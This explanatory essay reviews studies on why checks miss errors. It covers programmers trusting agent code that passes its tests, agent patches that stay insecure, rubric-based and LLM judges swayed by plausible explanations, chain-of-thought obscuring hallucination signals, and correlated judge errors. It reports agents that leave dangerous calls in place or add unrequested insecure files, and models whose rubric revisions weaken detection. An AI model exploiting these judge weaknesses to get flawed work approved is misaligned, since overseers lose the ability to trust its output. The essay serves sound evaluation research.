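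Ontario's surgical teams may have used the checklist badly, or the earlier study may have overstated its effect. *Surgical checklists* reports that hospitals have sometimes implemented the list poorly, and a team that ticks the boxes without doing what they describe would record a pass but get no benefit. Misuse would have to be very common, however, to explain the whole difference between the two results. If proper use cuts deaths by 47% and false ticks cut none, an 8.5% fall implies that Ontario's teams used the list properly in only about 18% of operations.

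The other explanation is study design. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the checklist's effect from anything else that improved over the same period. Scotland has better evidence. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes a study of its national programme, in which surgical deaths fell by 36.6% in relative terms. The death rate had been falling by 0.003 percentage points a year beforehand, and fell by 0.069 points a year while hospitals were adopting the checklist. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement, so better hospital care in general is an unlikely cause. But the checklist was introduced as part of a wider safety strategy, and the rest of that strategy may explain some of the fall.

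Small studies do little to settle the question. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes a British study of 965 orthopaedic operations in which the death rate went from 1.9% to 1.6%. If the two periods had similar numbers of patients, there were about nine deaths in the first and eight in the second, far too few to detect even a halving of the death rate. In an American study in the review, infections after colorectal surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but none of the other six specialties had a significant change and overall mortality did not improve.

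The checklist probably saves lives, though in most places it probably reduces deaths by less than 47%. These studies mostly measure deaths and complications, so they cannot show whether a completed list made surgeons less alert to problems that weren't on it.

### Programmers whose code had passed its checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that question with an experiment on 36 programmers. Each was given six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. A coding agent, an AI system that edits code by itself, wrote the first solution to each task. In each round, one solution was correct, one had a defect that made the automated checks fail, and one had a silent defect that passed them. Participants had to pass the checks before submitting their work, but the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

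In one task, the agent had to total each customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose this error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose it, because the total should be zero.

The researchers had usable results for 71 silent-defect cases. Participants repaired 28 and missed 43. Most of the repairs followed a single route:

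| Stage reached | Cases | Cases lost on the way to this stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 6 relied on the automated checks alone; 23 checked only in generic ways |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 5 checked the wrong risk |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 5 misread the evidence |
| Repaired it | 26 | 4 tried and failed |

The losses add up to 43. People made the other two repairs by inspecting and editing the code by hand, although a diagram in the paper attributes one of these repairs to a generic check.

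Two-thirds of the misses happened because nobody examined a relevant risk. After that, each stage lost only about one case in seven or eight. In 65 of the 71 cases, people went beyond the compulsory checks, often by rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its own work, so laziness explains little of this. In 34 of the 43 missed cases, they rated their confidence in the final solution at four or five out of five.

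It is unclear how much of this was due to the pass itself. One participant explained that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct", but nobody in the experiment faced a silent defect without passing checks, so there is no baseline. The closest evidence comes from silent defects that followed a visible failure. Participants repaired 12 of 24 when the defect came right after the failure, but only one of 11 when a correct solution came in between. Perhaps a single success was enough to restore their trust, but those 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks varied widely in difficulty, with repair rates from 8% to 75%.

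Between rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. The repair rate then rose from 27.8% (10 of 36) to 51.4% (18 of 35). Participants did extra checks at nearly the same rate (about 92% of cases in the first round and 91% in the second), but they were better at understanding what they found. Of the people who had produced evidence of a defect, 11 out of 15 recognised it in the first round and 19 out of 20 in the second. The share of cases with a relevant check also rose, from 50% to 63%, but that change could easily be due to chance.

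This is encouraging because it suggests that people can get better fairly quickly at looking for defects despite a pass. But everyone received the feedback, so the improvement could also come from practice, or from suspecting that the experiment contained traps, which one participant mentioned. People at work seldom learn this quickly which errors they missed. Confidence on the silent-defect tasks hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09, so the programmers improved without getting better at knowing when they were wrong.

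### Code that passes its tests and is still insecure

Security is a natural place to find missing items, because ordinary tests check whether a program does what its users want, not whether an attacker can misuse it. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave 150 security-related coding tasks to seven agent frameworks, the software that turns a language model into an agent or a team of agents. After discarding 20 invalid runs, they searched the remaining 1,030 for patches that passed the available functional tests but were still insecure.

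Automated security tools flagged 252 candidates, and manual review confirmed 170 as silent failures. In one illustrative case, a program built a system command from outside input, which lets an attacker run their own commands. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous call in place. The tests passed because they supplied only harmless inputs, so they did not check whether the vulnerability had been fixed.

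Four of the frameworks used several agents in roles such as planner, engineer and reviewer. The other three used one agent.

| | Multi-agent | Single-agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planned runs | 600 | 450 |
| Necessary protection missing | 54 | 28 |
| Protection attempted but inadequate | 20 | 16 |
| New vulnerability introduced | 41 | 11 |
| All silent failures | 115 | 55 |
| Silent failures per 100 planned runs | 19.2 | 12.2 |

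Newly introduced vulnerabilities account for more than 60% of the gap in the last row. Some of them were in configuration files and other supporting material that two of the multi-agent frameworks, ChatDev and MetaGPT, wrote without an explicit request. Functional tests of the requested code may not cover such files, so at least part of the gap seems to reflect a higher error rate, with the extra errors in places the tests did not check.

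Many of the multi-agent teams had a reviewer, and Bai and colleagues report that it rarely flagged the problem in the cases they confirmed. But they collected only flaws that survived to the final patch, which excludes any that a reviewer spotted and an engineer fixed, so the reviewers' detection rate remains unknown. A framework that passes more functional tests also has more chances to fail silently, because a patch that fails its tests counts as a visible failure.

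The 170 cases are about 16.5% of the valid runs, but this is a poor estimate of how often agents fail silently in general. The researchers chose later tasks partly to find rarer kinds of failure, and every framework ran on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model far weaker than current ones. The study is stronger evidence about the kinds of failure that functional tests miss than about their frequency.

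### Rubrics for AI judges

Developers also grade AI systems with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an LLM judge checks an answer against. Rubrics can help a lot. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked judges to grade security reports on simulated cloud systems. Without criteria, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every report that had left out an important finding. With six hand-written checks per cloud system, it caught every flaw in the same set and still passed about 96% of the correct reports.

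The hand-written checks missed flaws their author had not foreseen. In a larger set of reports, they caught all 60 with other kinds of flaws but none of the 12 that omitted a real weakness from outside the planned scenario. A second rubric caught all 12. A model had revised that rubric after seeing 36 reports and their correct verdicts, four of which had this kind of omission, and had added an open-ended check for whether the report mentioned every other real weakness.

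The researchers then asked models to review that rubric for ambiguity and gaps, this time without any correct verdicts to learn from. The three models' revisions could all pass for tidying up, but each lowered detection of the 12 omissions. Claude Opus deleted most of the open items, calling the check "vague", and detection fell to 25% in one run and 8% in another. Sonnet replaced the open item with a closed list of expected items, and detection fell to 25%. Claude Haiku kept the item, but for several systems it wrote the expected answer into the question. This left the check nearly empty, and detection fell to 67%.

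Medical rubrics have a similar weakness. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted single errors in medical answers, then scored the original and altered answers with the rubrics of three established benchmarks. The most common result was a tie. On HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote, the original beat the altered answer about 60% of the time, counting ties as half a win, compared with 50% for guessing. Wrong doses and wrong numerical cut-offs were among the errors the rubrics detected worst, probably because a rubric's author can hardly list every number a model might get wrong. Clinicians agreed that these errors could change a patient's treatment.

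Adding more items can also make a checklist reject more good answers. If an answer must pass every item, ten items that each wrongly fail 5% of good answers will pass only about 60% of them, assuming the mistakes are independent. When Asgari and colleagues lengthened a generic rubric from three items to ten on a set of answers that people had labelled for faithfulness to their sources, detection of unfaithful answers rose from 92.5% to 95%, but the share of faithful answers that passed fell from 77.5% to 41.2%.

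An AI judge can wrongly tick even a well-chosen item. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) compared 18 AI judges with human labels, averaging their accuracy on met and unmet items. The top scores were 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on records of coding agents' work, about the same as the human annotators' own labels before the researchers settled disagreements. A typical mistake was to accept partial fulfilment as complete. When the researchers asked for four or five verdicts on a coding record at once, every model they tested became less accurate, often by ten points or more. Checking a long list in a single pass may therefore produce more false ticks.

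Evidence is mixed on whether using a rubric is better than using none. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) found that selective use of checklists tended to help judges compare two answers, but helped less consistently when they scored answers directly. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), cites a result by Shen and colleagues in which carelessly generated rubrics cut the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 55.6% to 42.9% on a test for judges.

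### Agreement between graders

When several judges disagree, clarifying the disputed parts of the rubric can lead them to agree on a reading that human experts never had in mind. Han and Kim (2026) tried this kind of rewrite with five judges in *Agreement Without Alignment*. On news summaries, agreement between the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646, on a scale where one is perfect and zero is chance, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

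Han and Kim also found a false pass that a table of scores would hide. One criterion said that an answer must not ask follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that an answer broke this rule, but then marked the criterion as met.

The experiment by Asgari and colleagues is a more direct test than expert ratings of summaries, which don't count the errors found. Three Claude models, acting as judges, gave the same verdict on at least 98.6% of reports across six versions of the rubrics. With one version, they failed about 94% of correct reports, and with another they caught only one or two of the 12 unforeseen omissions. The judges agreed because they were applying the same list. In a separate trial, a model wrote its own test reports to check a rubric. The judge's verdicts matched the intended ones on 71 or 72 of the 72 test reports, but that rubric also led it to fail 94% of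 correct reports.

Combining graders that check for different things can catch more faults. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) describes a test in which graders checked the work of clinical AI agents for planted faults. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the faults but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a laboratory check. A rule-based checker caught 71% and a majority vote of LLM judges caught 87%, but the two together caught 97%, though such a combination can also raise more false alarms. The researchers also applied the rule-based checker to 587 ordinary runs that the benchmark had accepted, and it flagged nine. In each, the agent had correctly ordered nothing but had never looked up the laboratory result that would justify the decision.

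## Reasoning steps and explanations

Developers often have a model work through a problem in steps before it answers, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. It is the most familiar kind of reasoning scaffold, a structure that someone imposes on a model's work. Reasoning in steps may lead the model to make fewer or different mistakes. Whoever checks the answer may also reach a different verdict on the same answer because they have read an argument for it.

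Either effect can occur without the other. A developer can hide the reasoning from the reviewer, or ask a second model to justify an answer produced without reasoning.

### Explanations shown to AI judges

In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, AI judges became more willing to accept answers even though the answers never changed, so the explanations must account for the shift. The main set of their benchmark, JUPE, has 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to mislead models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini answered them, getting 84 right and 96 wrong, and also wrote the explanations. Each judge saw the picture, the question and GPT-5.4 mini's answer, but had no answer key.

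The rejection rates below are averages over the 14 judges. The last two columns show discriminability (d′) and acceptance threshold (c), calculated from those averages.

| Text attached to the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% | 0.63 | −0.88 |
| Empty explanation | 45.5% | 25.1% | 0.56 | −0.39 |
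| Reasoning about another question | 74.5% | 54.0% | 0.56 | 0.38 |

When step-by-step reasoning is attached, the judges' threshold falls by 0.42 and discriminability rises by 0.09. Averaging the changes judge by judge gives similar figures, −0.45 and +0.09. The 95% interval for the change in discriminability runs from −0.10 to +0.31, so the true change could be zero or a modest gain. Discriminability would have risen clearly if the explanations had carried much information about which answers were right. Instead, the judges accepted more answers, both right and wrong, which is why their overall accuracy barely fell.

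The empty explanation was a stock paragraph about examining the image carefully that did not mention the question or the answer. It made judges very slightly stricter, so the presence of text alone does not explain the effect. Reasoning taken from another question made them reject more than half of the correct answers. The judges evidently read the text and weighed whether it supported the answer. They also used the images. When the researchers gave 11 judges blank images, discriminability fell in 40 of 44 comparisons.

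Even after a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", it accepted the same answer 36% to 39% of the time when a plausible explanation was added. With the empty paragraph, it did so 10% of the time, which roughly indicates how often verdicts flip for no good reason.

Cai and colleagues also rewrote the explanations using 41 persuasion techniques, including threats and compliments. On average these worked no better than a plain justification, so filtering out manipulative language would do little to protect a judge.

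Step-by-step reasoning affected some models much more than others. The eight open-weight judges, all with 32 billion parameters or fewer, rejected 46% of wrong answers without the reasoning and 25% with it. The rate for the six proprietary judges fell from 37% to 33%, and two of them showed no drop. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 59 of the 96 wrong answers without the reasoning and 61 with it. Its threshold moved slightly towards rejection with any relevant text and by the same amount with the empty paragraph, so it seems to have given the explanations little weight. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna rejected 27 without the reasoning and 33 with it. Its discriminability rose by 0.22, but it rose by 0.29 with the empty paragraph, so useful content in the reasoning can't explain the improvement. Luna did become more likely to accept wrong answers on a separate set of questions about objects in photographs.

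All the judges ran at the lowest reasoning setting, which probably made them worse at the task. The study used only questions that GPT-5.4 could answer with extended thinking, but with reasoning off, GPT-5.4 rejected just 35% of the wrong answers before seeing any explanation. Asking judges to reason before giving a verdict did not remove the effect of persuasive explanations, and neither did knowing the answer. On 70 easier questions with deliberately wrong answers, the judges got 93% right when answering on their own, but persuasive explanations still lowered their rejection of the wrong answers from 84% to about 77%.

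Links to the evidence may have helped the law students who reviewed court papers with an AI assistant, but a similar aid here made judges less likely to reject wrong answers. On the questions about objects, 12 judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers with no explanation and 57.5% with a plain one. When the researchers also drew a red box around the object that the answer named, rejection fell to 50.3%. The box correctly showed where the object was, but the object was still the wrong answer.

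Since the judges' threshold for accepting answers moved, telling them to be stricter should undo some of the damage. In a test on ten judges, an instruction to be conservative about accepting answers raised the rejection rate for wrong answers by 25% in relative terms. Having the judge work out its own answer first raised it by 13%. The conservative instruction added 22.7 points for one judge and subtracted 1.0 for another, so developers would need to test it on the judge they use. They could also withhold the explanation. That seems sensible when the judge can check the answer directly, as it could here, but not when it must check the reasoning itself, as in a mathematical proof.

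### Explanations shown to people

People who can't solve a problem themselves depend even more on the explanation. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes an experiment in which five groups of 25 high-school graduates judged AI answers to entrance-exam problems for India's engineering colleges. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct verdict. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, the raw reasoning of the model DeepSeek R1, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, and arguments both for and against it.

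The paper concludes that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations increase "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Its tables support neither claim. False trust was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw no explanation, compared with 41.9% in the group that saw the reasoning trace.

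For escaped errors, the relevant figure is the share of wrong answers that people accept, W. Half of the answers were right, so the share that people judged correct, P, is the average of W and the share of right answers they accepted, R. Therefore

W = 2P − R.

For people who saw only the answer, this gives 2 × 57.3 − 60.9, or 53.7%. For those who saw the reasoning trace, it gives 2 × 64.5 − 76.0, or 53.0%. Another table in the paper reports W directly, and its figures agree with this calculation to within about a point and a half:

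| What people saw | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 54.2% | 60.4% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 54.0% | 75.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 51.0% | 66.0% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 58.0% | 74.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 46.9% | 67.7% | 0.54 |

Reasoning traces barely changed how many wrong answers people accepted, but raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points. A firm whose reviewers behaved like this would miss about as many errors as before and send back fewer good reports. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, and the two-sided arguments lowered it by about seven. People distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well with the traces as with the two-sided arguments.

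Most of these differences could be due to chance. Each percentage is based on about 100 verdicts, so the difference between two percentages has a standard error of roughly seven points. The improvement with two-sided arguments is only about one standard error. The best-supported change in the table is the increase in the share of right answers accepted with reasoning traces, which is a little over two standard errors.

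Palod and colleagues also asked people whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The published percentages imply that people rejected only about 16% of wrong answers when they found the reasoning trace helpful, and about 78% when they didn't. People may have called a trace helpful because it had already convinced them, so this doesn't prove that clearer traces cause more misses. But a firm that asked its reviewers whether they liked the explanations would learn very little about whether the explanations help them catch errors.

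Two-sided arguments did worse in a study of questions that people could judge for themselves. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had people rate how plausible answers to common-sense questions were, from 1 to 5. One question asked where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The right answer was the bedroom, and the argument against it, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, was that many people share theirs.

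Without arguments, people rated right answers 1.8 points above wrong ones on one set of questions and 1.9 points on another. With arguments for and against, those gaps shrank to 1.0 and 1.5, mainly because people became less sure of the right answers. With only an argument in favour, both gaps were about 1.0, and ratings of the wrong answers rose by almost half a point.

The two studies are compatible if an argument against an answer is useful mainly to people who could not otherwise judge the answer. Someone who already knows that bedrooms are private gets only a reason to doubt the answer. The comparison is loose because Palta and colleagues took the ratings made without arguments from an earlier study, and because rating an answer's plausibility is different from deciding whether to accept it.

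### Faults in the reasoning itself

Showing reviewers the reasoning also gives them more to inspect, and a visible mistake in one step could alert them to a bad answer. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one AI judgement each about whether a pictured situation was morally acceptable, along with step-by-step reasoning that was either clean or had a planted error. People flagged 69.0% of contradictions and 66.3% of invented details, but only 39.4% of omissions, where a necessary step was missing. They also flagged 15.5% of the clean reasoning. Discriminability, which accounts for those false alarms, was about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for invented details and 0.75 for omissions.

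Readers can see a contradiction in the text, but they have to work out for themselves that a step is missing. Some readers may also have noticed the gap but thought the missing step too obvious to state, in which case they didn't really overlook it. Omissions were the errors people noticed least, yet they were the most common kind when Park and colleagues examined the ordinary output of six models.

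Confident wording made people less critical. They flagged 40.5% of reasoning written in a confident tone, compared with 50.4% in a hedged tone. These figures appear to include reasoning without flaws, since people flagged about 58% of the flawed reasoning on average. At least part of the drop could therefore come from people accepting reasoning more readily, whether or not it was flawed. The confident tone did not raise their stated trust or their agreement with the verdict, so a survey of users' trust would not have shown the change.

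The study can show which faults people overlook, but because everyone in it saw some reasoning, it can't show whether they would have judged the verdicts better without any.

AI models had the same weakness. The six models found between 30% and 68% of omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions. How the researchers asked made a large difference:

| Prompt given to the model | Omissions found | Clean reasoning flagged | d′ |
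| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General question about errors | 31% | 20% | 0.3 |
| Question setting out the types of error | 79% | 20% | 1.6 |
| Question aimed at omissions | 90% | 50% | 1.3 |

Giving the model a short list of error types to look for made it much better at telling reasoning with hidden errors from clean reasoning. Asking it only about omissions caught a few more of them, but only because the model became more likely to flag anything.

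### Fewer errors with weaker warning signs

Having a model reason before it answers can also change the signals that automatic error detectors rely on. One such signal is the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer, which is often lower when the answer is wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured how much reasoning weakens this signal.

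They used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the signal ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect. Because AUROC compares every wrong answer with every right one, it does not depend on where a developer sets the alarm threshold or how common errors are.

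On ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions, step-by-step prompting raised the accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B from 90.5% to 97.7%, while AUROC fell from 86.0 to 77.4. To estimate the effect on escaped errors, suppose a developer sets the alarm to wrongly flag 10% of right answers. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, then AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d′ is the distance between the curves' means in standard deviations. The detection rate follows from d′.

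| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers | about 111 | about 27 |
| AUROC | 86.0 | 77.4 |
| Discriminability (d′) | 1.53 | 1.06 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 41% |
| Escaped errors | about 45 | about 16 |

Each remaining error is more likely to escape, but the total number of escaped errors falls by almost two-thirds. Even if the signal had become useless, only 27 errors would have escaped, still fewer than 45. Turning the reasoning off to preserve the warning signs would be a mistake here.

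An AUROC based on 27 errors is uncertain by about five points, so this result alone does not show that the signal weakened. The same model's score also fell from 80.0 to 76.1 on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. With over a thousand errors remaining on that test, the drop is too large to be chance.

Reasoning does more harm when it fails to improve the answers. Cheng and colleagues tested least-to-most prompting, in which a model solves easier subproblems first, on 1,221 common-sense questions. Llama's accuracy stayed at about 90%, while AUROC fell from 79.8 to 76.2. By the same calculation, escaped errors would rise from about 65 to 75. The drop in AUROC is small enough to be chance, but it illustrates how a scaffold could make a system worse without changing its error rate.

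The weaker signal has two plausible explanations. Reasoning may make a model more confident in its mistakes. By the time it picks an answer, it has written several sentences that point to that answer, so the choice looks almost certain whether or not those sentences are true. Or reasoning may mostly fix the mistakes that the model was unsure about, leaving those it was always confident in. This second effect would be harmless, like overlap between two reviewers, because it would not hide any error that used to be visible.

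Models do seem to become more confident in at least some of their mistakes. One model gave a wrong answer when asked to name the actor Walter Matthau's first film. With least-to-most prompting, it added that it was relying on sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia, and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Asking the question many times was more revealing, because the model occasionally named the correct film.

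Cheng and colleagues then tested eight detection methods on factual questions and news summaries, using four models and three kinds of step-by-step prompt. AUROC fell in 440 of the 768 combinations, or 57%, though this count treats tiny and large falls the same. Results varied by method. A method that has the model check its answer against other samples got worse in 68 of 96 combinations, while EigenScore, which measures disagreement among repeated answers, got worse in exactly half.

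*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) suggests that signs of an error may remain in a model's neuron activity even when they fade from its answer probabilities. Vaddi and Vaddi trained simple classifiers to predict errors from neuron activity in five models, with separate classifiers for direct and step-by-step answers. In 6 of the 30 combinations of model and subject, the model gave identical answers with both prompts. In the other 24, step-by-step prompting improved detection 18 times and worsened it six times. With Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Challenge, where the AUROC of answer probabilities had fallen by almost nine points, the classifier's score barely changed, from 79.7 to 79.6.

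These classifiers must be trained on examples of errors, and they work poorly outside the subject they were trained on. Without step-by-step prompting, their average AUROC was 78.3 within the same subject and 56.3 on a different one. A team that adds reasoning to its pipeline should therefore retest its error detector, and retrain it if it can.

Vaddi and Vaddi used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the ARC-Challenge results come from a model of similar size released in 2024. Today's leading models are far more capable, and many were trained to reason at length, so the size of these effects may not carry over. Outside teams often can't run the same test on these models because they don't have access to the models' internal activity.

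### Errors that a scaffold leaves behind

Scaffolds that divide a task into fixed stages and hand the mechanical ones to ordinary code can remove some categories of error while hardly affecting others. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Iyer, Khetharpal and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that turns written rules for a contact centre into workflows, which are graphs of actions for software to carry out. A rule might raise a waiting customer's priority every ten seconds for three minutes, then end the conversation.

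In the simplest version, a model writes the finished workflow code from a single long prompt. In the full version, the model first selects the vocabulary it needs and then writes a compact outline, which an ordinary program expands into code. The researchers tested these two versions, and two others with only part of the scaffold, on 635 rules with four models.

| Errors per 100 prompts | Single prompt | With scaffolding |
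| --- | --- | --- |
| Part of the rule missing | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| Exclusions handled wrongly | 8.3 | 3.7 |
| Invalid code | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| "And" and "or" confused | 6.3 to 7.2 | 6.3 to 7.2 |
| Actions in the wrong order | 12.5 | 9.1 to 13.7 |

The full version had the lowest figure for ordering errors, and a version that selected vocabulary but still had the model write the code had the highest. The categories are approximate because the researchers sorted the errors by searching for keywords in an LLM judge's explanations.

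Invalid code is the easiest of these errors to notice, since software can detect it automatically. A workflow with its actions in the wrong order is harder to notice because the code is valid but does the wrong thing. With the full scaffold, nearly all the remaining failures are of this silent kind, though there are fewer of them than with the single prompt. Averaged over the four models, the judge marked about 28 of every 100 single-prompt workflows as failures, and about 27 of those 28 were valid code. With the full scaffold, it marked about 20 of every 100 as failures.

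One model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, did not benefit from the full scaffold. With the single prompt, it produced invalid code for 3.5% of rules, and the judge failed 33.2% of its workflows in total. The full scaffold removed almost all the invalid code, but the judge then failed 35.4% of workflows, a rise small enough to be chance. The share of workflows that would run but do the wrong thing seems to have risen from about 30% to about 35%, while a developer watching for crashes would have seen a clear improvement.

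People review these workflows before Microsoft's customers use them, but Iyer and colleagues did not measure how well the reviewers spot each kind of error. If the reviewers are as bad at noticing omissions as the people who read the moral judgements, the scaffold has removed many of the errors that reviewers would be most likely to miss.

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a scaffold can improve a model's performance. Strong models wrote harnesses for a weaker one, GPT-5.4 mini. A harness is the ordinary code around a model that runs its tool calls, passes on results and decides what happens next. GPT-5.4 mini answered 3,900 questions about what characters in a story know, believe or want. Its average score across the four benchmarks was 49% by itself and 91% with the best harness.

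The eight strongest harnesses corrected 83% of the answers that the model had got wrong and spoiled 7% of those it had got right. If the model's original error rate is e, a harness like this reduces errors only when

0.83e > 0.07(1−e), or e > 7.8%.

GPT-5.4 mini was wrong about half the time, so it had a lot of room to improve. The stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash got worse in 9 of 20 comparisons. On one benchmark, its score fell from 98% unaided to an average of 96% with a harness, as the formula would predict. On another, it fell from 82% to 77% even though it had plenty of errors to correct, so the break-even point varies with the model and the task.

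The best harness for GPT-5.4 mini corrected 1,717 wrong answers and made 105 correct ones wrong. Errors fell from roughly 1,940 to about 330, and nearly a third of those 330 were new. A team that tested the harness only on the model's old mistakes would have missed all the new ones.

Accuracy rose much more with the share of questions that ordinary code answered without the model (a correlation of 0.72) than with step-by-step reasoning. Harnesses that forced the model to reason step by step averaged 76.5%, compared with 75.8% for the rest. The seven harnesses that added a pass to verify answers averaged 67.9%, compared with 77.5% for those without one. Weaker models may have written those seven, so the verification may not have caused the lower scores.

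Code makes the same mistake every time, which is the common-mode problem that Sagan described. Qian and colleagues found that one faulty rule could change accuracy by tens of points across a benchmark of more than a thousand questions. Failures this large are at least easy to detect when the answers are known. The models that wrote the harnesses could test them on 195 questions with known answers, and the best score on those questions closely predicted the final accuracy (correlation 0.96).

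## AI judges that share the mistakes of the models they check

In many AI pipelines, one model writes a draft, an LLM judge checks it, and the first model revises whatever the judge rejects, often until the judge approves. The judge may be a different model, the same model in a fresh conversation, or a panel of models that vote. If the judge tends to make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the draft, it will approve many of the errors it is meant to catch.

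### Correlated misses

Suppose the report-writing firm uses two judges, each of which misses 30% of wrong drafts. If the misses are independent, both judges miss 9%. Usually, though, some errors are hard for both. If each judge misses a share m of the errors and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

share missed by both = m² + ρ·m(1−m).

With a correlation of 0.6, the chance that both judges miss an error is 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.21, or 21.6%. Out of 1,000 wrong drafts, 216 get past both judges instead of 90. The second judge still helps, because one judge alone would miss 300. But it catches only 28% of the errors the first judge missed, compared with 70% of all errors. If the firm tested each judge separately and multiplied the miss rates, it would underestimate the number of errors that get past both by more than half.

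Researchers often summarise a panel by its effective number of judges, which is the number of independent judges whose average vote would vary equally little. If the votes of n judges each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²[1+(n−1)ρ]/n. For independent judges it would be σ²/n, so

effective number = n/(1+(n−1)ρ).

If the correlation (ρ) between judges' errors is 0.6, two judges are equivalent to 1.25 independent judges, and a hundred are equivalent to 1.66. No panel can exceed the equivalent of 1/ρ, or about 1.67, independent judges.

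This formula describes the variance of an average vote. It does not give the chance that every judge misses the same error, because that also depends on how misses overlap among three or more judges. Here are two possible panels of three:

| | Panel A | Panel B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors each judge misses | 30% | 30% |
| Errors each pair misses | 15% | 15% |
| Effective number of judges | 1.9 | 1.9 |
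| Errors all three miss | 0% | 15% |
| Errors at least two miss | 45% | 15% |

Whenever an error gets past a judge in panel A, it gets past exactly two. In panel B, it gets past either one judge or all of them. If a single flag is enough to stop a draft, panel A catches every error and panel B misses 15%. If two judges must agree to stop a draft, panel A misses 45%, which is worse than using one judge. The firm therefore needs to measure directly how often its judges miss the same error, under the voting rule it plans to use.

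### Programs that failed together

Software engineers had a similar problem in the 1980s. To make critical systems more reliable, some proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the versions vote on each output. The method works best if the versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether they do. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson then ran each version on a million random test cases and compared its outputs with those of a trusted version.

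Six of the programs never failed, and all but four were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently, and eight failed on two of those tests.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. The shared faults involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher is an unlikely cause. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Alternatively, testing may catch unusual mistakes more easily and leave the common ones behind. AI pipelines could have the same problem, since each check removes the errors it can detect and passes on the rest.

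Voting would still have helped a great deal. An average program working alone failed on about 700 tests in a million. The published counts imply that if an engineer picked three of the programs at random, two or more would be wrong on about 37 tests in a million. If the programs had failed independently, that figure would have been about one in a million. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have been right to use voting, but would have underestimated its failure rate by a factor of more than thirty. Knight and Leveson had tested only one small application, and they said the method might still work if engineers allowed for coincident failures.

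### Language models with the same wrong answers

Language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on a Stanford leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

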